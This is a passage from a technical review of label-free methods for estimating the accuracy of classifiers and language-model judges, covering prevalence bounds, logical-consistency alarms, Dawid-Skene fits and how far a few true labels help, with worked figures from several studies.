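Outside evidence about the classifiers' accuracy can bound the prevalence without any assumption about dependence between their errors. To calculate such bounds for the toxicity data, Chen and colleagues estimated each model's sensitivity and specificity from the expert labels and took lower confidence limits, which for GPT-4 were 0.755 and 0.823. GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of the texts toxic, so the prevalence must lie between (0.562 + 0.823 − 1)/0.823 = 0.468 and 0.562/0.755 = 0.744.

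This range contains the true value, 0.650, but it is also wide enough to contain the mistaken estimate of 0.51. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 do not narrow it, because their ranges, 0.351 to 0.785 and 0.105 to 0.906, both contain GPT-4's. Using the full table of patterns does not narrow it either, so without assuming independence, the three classifiers together give no tighter bounds here than GPT-4 alone.

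Recording which model gave which answer is still useful. If an analyst stores only the number of "toxic" votes for each text, the range widens to between 0.308 and 0.788, because the analyst can no longer tell the votes of good models from those of bad ones.

The method needs a labelled sample large enough to establish the accuracy limits, and it assumes that those limits also hold for the new items. If both conditions are met, the range stays valid even when every classifier relies on the same wrong feature.

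### Ruling out claims by arithmetic

We can draw some conclusions about accuracy without labels and without assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent. In the running example, A and B disagree on 26% of the items. On each of those items, one of them is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least 26%, and they cannot both be more than 87% accurate. Their true accuracies are 84% and 86%.

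Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, build an alarm from even less information, using only the number of times each classifier gave each label. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every classifier on each class. The procedure then checks whether any possible number of truly positive items would allow all the classifiers to meet that minimum. If none would, at least one classifier must be below it.

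For two classifiers whose positive rates differ by *d*, the result means that they cannot both be more than 1 − *d* accurate on both classes. A and B answer "positive" on 48% and 38% of the items, so the limit is 90%. On the toxicity data, GPT-4 and Claude-2 have positive rates of 56% and 27%, so the limit is 71%. Claude-2 caught only 35% of the toxic texts, but the alarm does not identify which classifier is at fault. With the standard set at 50%, which the 2024 paper uses for illustration, the alarm would go off only if the positive rates differed by at least 50 percentage points.

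Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, extends the method to more labels. In the paper's example, a panel of researchers and GPT-4 each graded 25 comparisons between two language models' responses as "first is better", "second is better" or "tie". The researchers gave these grades 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that no answer key would allow both graders to exceed 46% accuracy on every label.

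This threshold is too low. Suppose the correct grades were 6, 15 and 4. The researchers could then be right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4, while GPT-4 could be right on 4, 15 and 3. Both would score at least 67% on every label. No answer key allows both to do better than that, so the alarm should ring only for a standard above 67%. (The paper's item-by-item list gives GPT-4 counts of 5, 18 and 2, which lead to the same limit.)

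Logical checks can only rule claims out, and only when classifiers disagree. Classifiers that make the same mistakes never disagree, so the checks cannot detect their errors, a limitation noted in both papers. For A and its copy B, the checks cannot rule out any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

An earlier paper, *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023), proposes a warning sign for shared errors. The solution for three independent classifiers involves a square root. In a finite test, every accuracy is a ratio of whole numbers, so an irrational root means that the errors were not exactly uncorrelated. But even independent classifiers almost never have exactly uncorrelated errors in a finite sample, so the warning will appear nearly every time. It can also fail to appear when classifiers share all their mistakes. For two copies and a third classifier, the square roots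 are 0.5 and 0.08, both rational, so the estimates of 100% and 58% pass the check.

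## Measured performance and the value of a few true labels

Researchers test the model on data sets whose true labels are known. They fit it to the classifiers' answers without those labels, then measure how often the inferred labels are right and how close the estimated accuracies are to the real ones. A fit can look acceptable on the labels and still get the accuracies badly wrong, as it did for the copied pair in the previous section. Most published tests report only how often the inferred labels are right.

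### How often the inferred labels are right

The nine small language models in Rozza and colleagues' 25-start experiment are a favourable case because they differ so much in ability. The weakest answers 24% of the questions correctly and the strongest 75%. To compare with the label-free fit, they also set the weights of the same vote from each model's measured accuracy, which requires about 780 true labels. The scores are averages over the same ten splits as before.

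| Method | One answer per model | Eight sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 63.0% | 71.4% |
| One-coin Dawid-Skene, no labels | 72.3% | 76.9% |
| Same vote, weights from true labels | 73.0% | 76.2% |
| Strongest model alone | 75.0% | 75.3% |

The fitted model beat equal voting by 9.3 points with single answers and by 5.5 points with eight samples. Most of the gain came from one third of the questions, those where at least one model had the right answer but that answer did not win the vote. With eight samples, the fitted model found the right answer to 55.5% of these questions, compared with 6.2% for the ordinary majority vote.

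The gain over the strongest single model is much smaller. With one answer per model, the weighted panel of nine did worse than its best member, although an analyst needs labels to know which member is best. With eight answers per model, the panel led by about two points, but three quarters of that lead came from 120 arithmetic problems on which the strongest model is weak. On the 1,200 questions from the two largest sources, the panel and the strongest model did equally well.

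True labels did not improve the weights. The label-free weights scored 0.6 points higher than the labelled ones, with an interval from −0.6 to +2.0 once Rozza and colleagues allowed for the variation from refitting. Labels did help in small panels. Across all 84 panels of three models, the label-free weights scored on average 0.9 points lower than the labelled ones and 0.7 points lower than the panel's best member. With seven models, the label-free weights scored higher than both.

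Rozza and colleagues also reran SkillAggregation, a 2024 method that trains a small language model to infer the correct answer from the question's text while it estimates each judge's skill. On the 1,440 multiple-choice questions, it scored 73.2%, compared with 76.6% for the much simpler one-coin model.

Other panels gained little or nothing. In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether a passage from a company's financial statements complies with a given accounting rule, with the possible labels "complied", "not complied" and "not applicable". The models disagreed on 8,837 of about 20,000 passage-rule pairs, and human analysts labelled those.

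| Method | Accuracy on the disputed pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% |
| Dawid-Skene, full confusion matrices | 64.1% |
| Dawid-Skene, one-coin | 66.8% |
| MACE | 74.8% |
| Always "not applicable" | 73.9% |

Dawid-Skene matched the majority vote to three decimal places on every measure, and both were well behind Gemini. A program that always answered "not applicable" would have beaten every method in the table except MACE. MACE is a related model that assumes a classifier either gives the true label or falls back on a habitual answer. That assumption suits GPT-4.1, which answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these pairs.

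When the models split two to one, the two in the majority are right or wrong together, so the sum of the three accuracies, 159%, counts the majority's 64% twice. The outvoted model was therefore right on about 31% of the pairs, which left plenty to gain over majority voting.

Akasukpe and colleagues attribute the tie to the number of parameters, which they say three classifiers cannot determine. But with three classes and three classifiers, the model has 20 unknowns and the data provide 26 free numbers. If the fit used only the disputed pairs, that selection is a more likely cause. Whenever two models agree on a disputed pair, the third must disagree, which violates conditional independence. GPT-4.1 is also close to guessing on these pairs, and when one of three classifiers guesses, it is hard to tell from the answers which of the other two is better. The human labels are noisy as well. On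 161 pairs that three analysts all labelled, two analysts agreed 65.8% of the time on average.

Kohli's nine judges gave similar results, with Dawid-Skene never more than 1.3 points from the majority vote. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested larger panels that choose the better of two responses. With 38 judges and 350 pairs from the JudgeBench benchmark, Dawid-Skene was right on 70.9% of pairs and the majority vote on 70.4%. With 104 judges and 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, the figures were 92.7% and 90.2%.

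True labels also helped with Li's panels. When Li used the true labels of half the pairs to find the three most accurate judges, and took a weighted vote of those three, accuracy rose to 80.3% on JudgeBench and 95.7% on RewardBench. A vote of all 38 JudgeBench judges, weighted by their accuracies as measured with the true labels, reached only 73.9%. If the judges' errors were independent and the weights correct, adding the other 35 judges could not have lowered the accuracy. Noise in the weights probably explains some of the drop, but shared errors must explain much of it.

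### How close the estimated accuracies are

The most direct test of the estimated accuracies is by Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*. They used seven tasks, each with four to nine trained classifiers. Every method received the classifiers' answers on 1,000 unlabelled items and on 20, 50 or 100 labelled ones. They compared each estimated accuracy with the classifier's accuracy on a separate labelled set of several thousand items, and repeated this for 50 random draws. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

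| Task | 20 labels alone | Dawid-Skene, 20 labels | 100 labels alone | Dawid-Skene, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care within 12 hours | 5.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Return to the emergency department | 5.1 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Hospital admission | 7.3 | 19.6 | 3.6 | 17.8 |
| Molecule blocks a virus | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Toxic comment | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| News topic (four classes) | 5.5 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
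| Sentence entailment (three classes) | 7.5 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 10.7 |

In four of seven tasks, Dawid-Skene with 1,000 unlabelled items estimated the classifiers' accuracy more closely than grading the classifiers on 20 true labels did. Grading them on 50 true labels gave a closer estimate than Dawid-Skene in all seven.

The model's accuracy estimates are worst for hospital admission because the classifiers share errors. The nine classifiers are three kinds of program, each trained three times with different random seeds, and their outputs have an average correlation of 0.93. Each is right on about 74% of patients, but they almost always agree, so the model must have estimated their accuracy at close to 94%.

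The errors of 4 or 5 points in estimated accuracy on the other two-class tasks are less impressive than they look. Only 3% to 11% of the items in those tasks are positive, and the classifiers are right 88% to 98% of the time, about as often as a program that always answers "negative". Assuming every classifier was perfect would have given errors of only 2 to 12 points.

The toxic-comment results also show that Dawid-Skene can rank classifiers incorrectly. Three of the seven classifiers have a true accuracy of about 92%, and the other four are between 88% and 89%. Dawid-Skene estimated the accuracy of three of the weaker ones at 95% to 96%, level with its estimates for the strongest. It estimated the fourth, which had been trained by a different method from the other six, at 85%. That classifier is as accurate as the other weak ones but agreed with the panel less.

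The ranking is more reliable when the true accuracies are far apart. Rozza and colleagues tested two related label-free estimators on their nine models, whose accuracies range from 24% to 75%. Both estimators ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy, but overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 14 percentage points and the other by 10.

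Comparing Dawid-Skene with Shanmugam and colleagues' own method, SSME, shows how much of Dawid-Skene's error comes from its assumptions. SSME also runs EM with a hidden true label, but it uses the classifiers' probability scores instead of their yes-or-no answers, and it estimates the joint distribution of all the scores within each class without assuming independence. With 20 labels, it was off by 1.5 points on average over the five two-class tasks, against 7.5 for Dawid-Skene and 5.9 for the labels alone. But SSME's joint distributions become hard to estimate as the number of classes and classifiers grows. On a nine-class image task with four classifiers, its standard version was off by 8.8 points, against 5.8 for Dawid-Skene, while a version that models the distributions with a neural network was off by 2.7.

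### Posterior uncertainty as a warning sign

The model also gives each item a posterior, but it is far too high to be read as the probability that the label is right. In Rozza and colleagues' fit with eight sampled answers, the chosen answers had an average posterior of 0.991 but were right 76.9% of the time.

Li measures the same problem with the log loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the method gave to the correct answer. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.693. On JudgeBench, Dawid-Skene's verdicts were right on 70.9% of the pairs, but its log loss was 1.682, worse than answering "50%" every time. On RewardBench its log loss was 0.470.

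An overconfident posterior can still be useful for sorting items if wrong verdicts tend to have less extreme posteriors than right ones. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tests this on five benchmarks by checking whether the entropy of an item's Dawid-Skene posterior tends to be higher when the majority vote of a panel of language models is wrong. The entropy is 0 when the posterior is 0 or 1 and highest when it is one half. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance.

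| Benchmark | Judges | Majority vote wrong | Wrong in the half with the lowest entropy | AUROC, Dawid-Skene entropy | AUROC, SCUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 17 | 34.3% | 22.2% | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 6 | 19.4% | 12.2% | 0.674 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 17 | 23.0% | 9.3% | 0.730 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 5 | 37.1% | 26.5% | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 5 | 21.0% | 20.0% | 0.546 | 0.632 |

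The entropy helps distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones on the first three benchmarks. A user who accepted the more certain half of the MMLU verdicts and sent the rest to people would cut the error rate among the accepted verdicts from 23% to 9%. On LLMEval², which had only 40 test items, the entropy was barely better than chance. SCUR, the paper's own score, did better than the entropy on all five benchmarks, though its lead on LLMBar is well within the variation between trials. SCUR also uses each judge's stated probabilities and, where available, how much the verdicts change when the two answers swap places.

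Checking the items with the highest entropy will not find errors that the whole panel shares, because unanimous answers give the most extreme posteriors and therefore the lowest entropy. One example is the toxic texts in the previous section that all three models labeled harmless.

### What a small labelled sample adds

EM can include labelled items by fixing their posteriors at 1 or 0 in the E-step and counting them with the other items' soft labels in the M-step. If the model's assumptions hold, the labels add a little precision. In the running example, the estimate of A's sensitivity from the unlabelled answers has a standard error of 0.016. A hundred random labelled items would include about 40 positives, and an estimate from those alone would have a standard error of 0.047.

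If the assumptions fail, the unlabelled items dominate the estimate because they outnumber the labelled ones. In the copied-pair example, with A and B right 70% of the time, adding 100 labelled items to 1,000 unlabelled ones reveals 30 errors by A. The fit still treats A as right on nearly all the other items, so it estimates A's accuracy as 1 − 30/1,100, or about 97%. The labelled items alone would have given 70%.

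In Shanmugam and colleagues' results on the news task, Dawid-Skene's error was 6.70 points with 20 labels, 6.51 with 50 and 6.20 with 100. We would get almost exactly these figures if the labels corrected the estimate on the labelled items and changed nothing on the other 1,000. An analyst can give the labelled items more weight in the M-step, but holding some out to check the fit is usually more informative.

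Very few labels are enough to determine which class is which. In the running example, the correct solution labels 90% of the items correctly and the mirror solution 10%. Choosing the solution that gets more of five labelled items right picks the correct one more than 99% of the time. Shanmugam and colleagues prove, for an idealized version of their problem, that the part of the error caused by naming the classes wrongly shrinks exponentially with the number of labels.

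Labels can also supply EM's starting values, though this may not help much. On the toxic-comment data, Shanmugam and colleagues started SSME from the nearest labelled items instead of from the classifiers' scores. The error in the estimated accuracies fell by 0.3 points with 50 or 100 labels and rose by 1.2 points with 20.

Using a few true labels to choose a method's setting can greatly improve its accuracy. A variant of SkillAggregation scored 49.6% on Rozza and colleagues' multiple-choice questions at its published setting and 73.2% when they used 250 labelled questions to choose the setting.

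The best use of a small labelled sample is to check the estimated accuracies. Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 randomly chosen labelled items. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, so its true accuracy is probably between 72% and 88%. If the unlabelled fit put it at 94%, the fit is almost certainly wrong. The estimates for the hospital-admission classifiers would be off by more than four standard errors, and those for the copied pair by more than six. The check could easily miss a smaller error. If B copied A on only a tenth of the items, the fit would put both at 75% instead of 70%, a difference of about one standard error.

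The check is much less informative when a class is rare. A hundred random patients from the intensive-care task include about six positives, far too few to test a sensitivity estimate.

A hundred labels are also too few to rank classifiers that are close in accuracy. If one classifier is 83% accurate and another 80%, with independent errors, the difference measured on 100 shared items has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the worse classifier will score higher nearly three times in ten. An analyst needs about 1,340 randomly chosen labels for the 3-point difference to equal two standard errors. With two classes, only the items on which the classifiers disagree affect their order, so labeling just those reduces the number to about 400.

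Li reports a much larger benefit from far fewer labels. The labels are used to fit a calibrator, a formula with three adjustable numbers that corrects a panel's raw probability. On RewardBench, the full panel reached a log loss of 0.01 with 75 labels, while a panel of the five most accurate judges needed more than 300 to match it. Li concludes that a limited budget is better used to calibrate the full panel than to pick the best judges.

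These results are suspiciously good. After calibration, even the plain majority vote on JudgeBench has a log loss of 0.023. A wrong verdict has a log loss of at least 0.693, so at most 3.3% of the calibrated verdicts can be wrong, although the majority vote itself is wrong on 29.6% of the pairs. A three-parameter correction to the vote share cannot fix that many errors by using the votes better. The likely explanation is that the data code the correct response as the same option in nearly every pair, so the calibrator can learn to choose that option whatever the judges answered. Li shuffled the order in which the added judges saw the two responses, but that does not change how the data code the answer. If so, the budget curves mostly show how fast a calibrator learns to always give the same answer, and only a rerun with the coding shuffled would show how much 75 labels help.

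Calibration is still a sensible use of labels, because fitting a formula with three parameters takes far fewer labels than estimating a set of confusion matrices.

Labels on disputed items help to rank classifiers, but they cannot reveal mistakes that all the classifiers share. In the accounting study, people labelled only the disputed pairs, not the 11,161 on which the three models agreed. Even a few labels on items like these can reveal shared mistakes. In the previous section's toxicity data, labelling 20 random texts from the 348 that all three models classified as harmless would reveal about five toxic ones, whereas the fitted model predicts that there would most likely be none.
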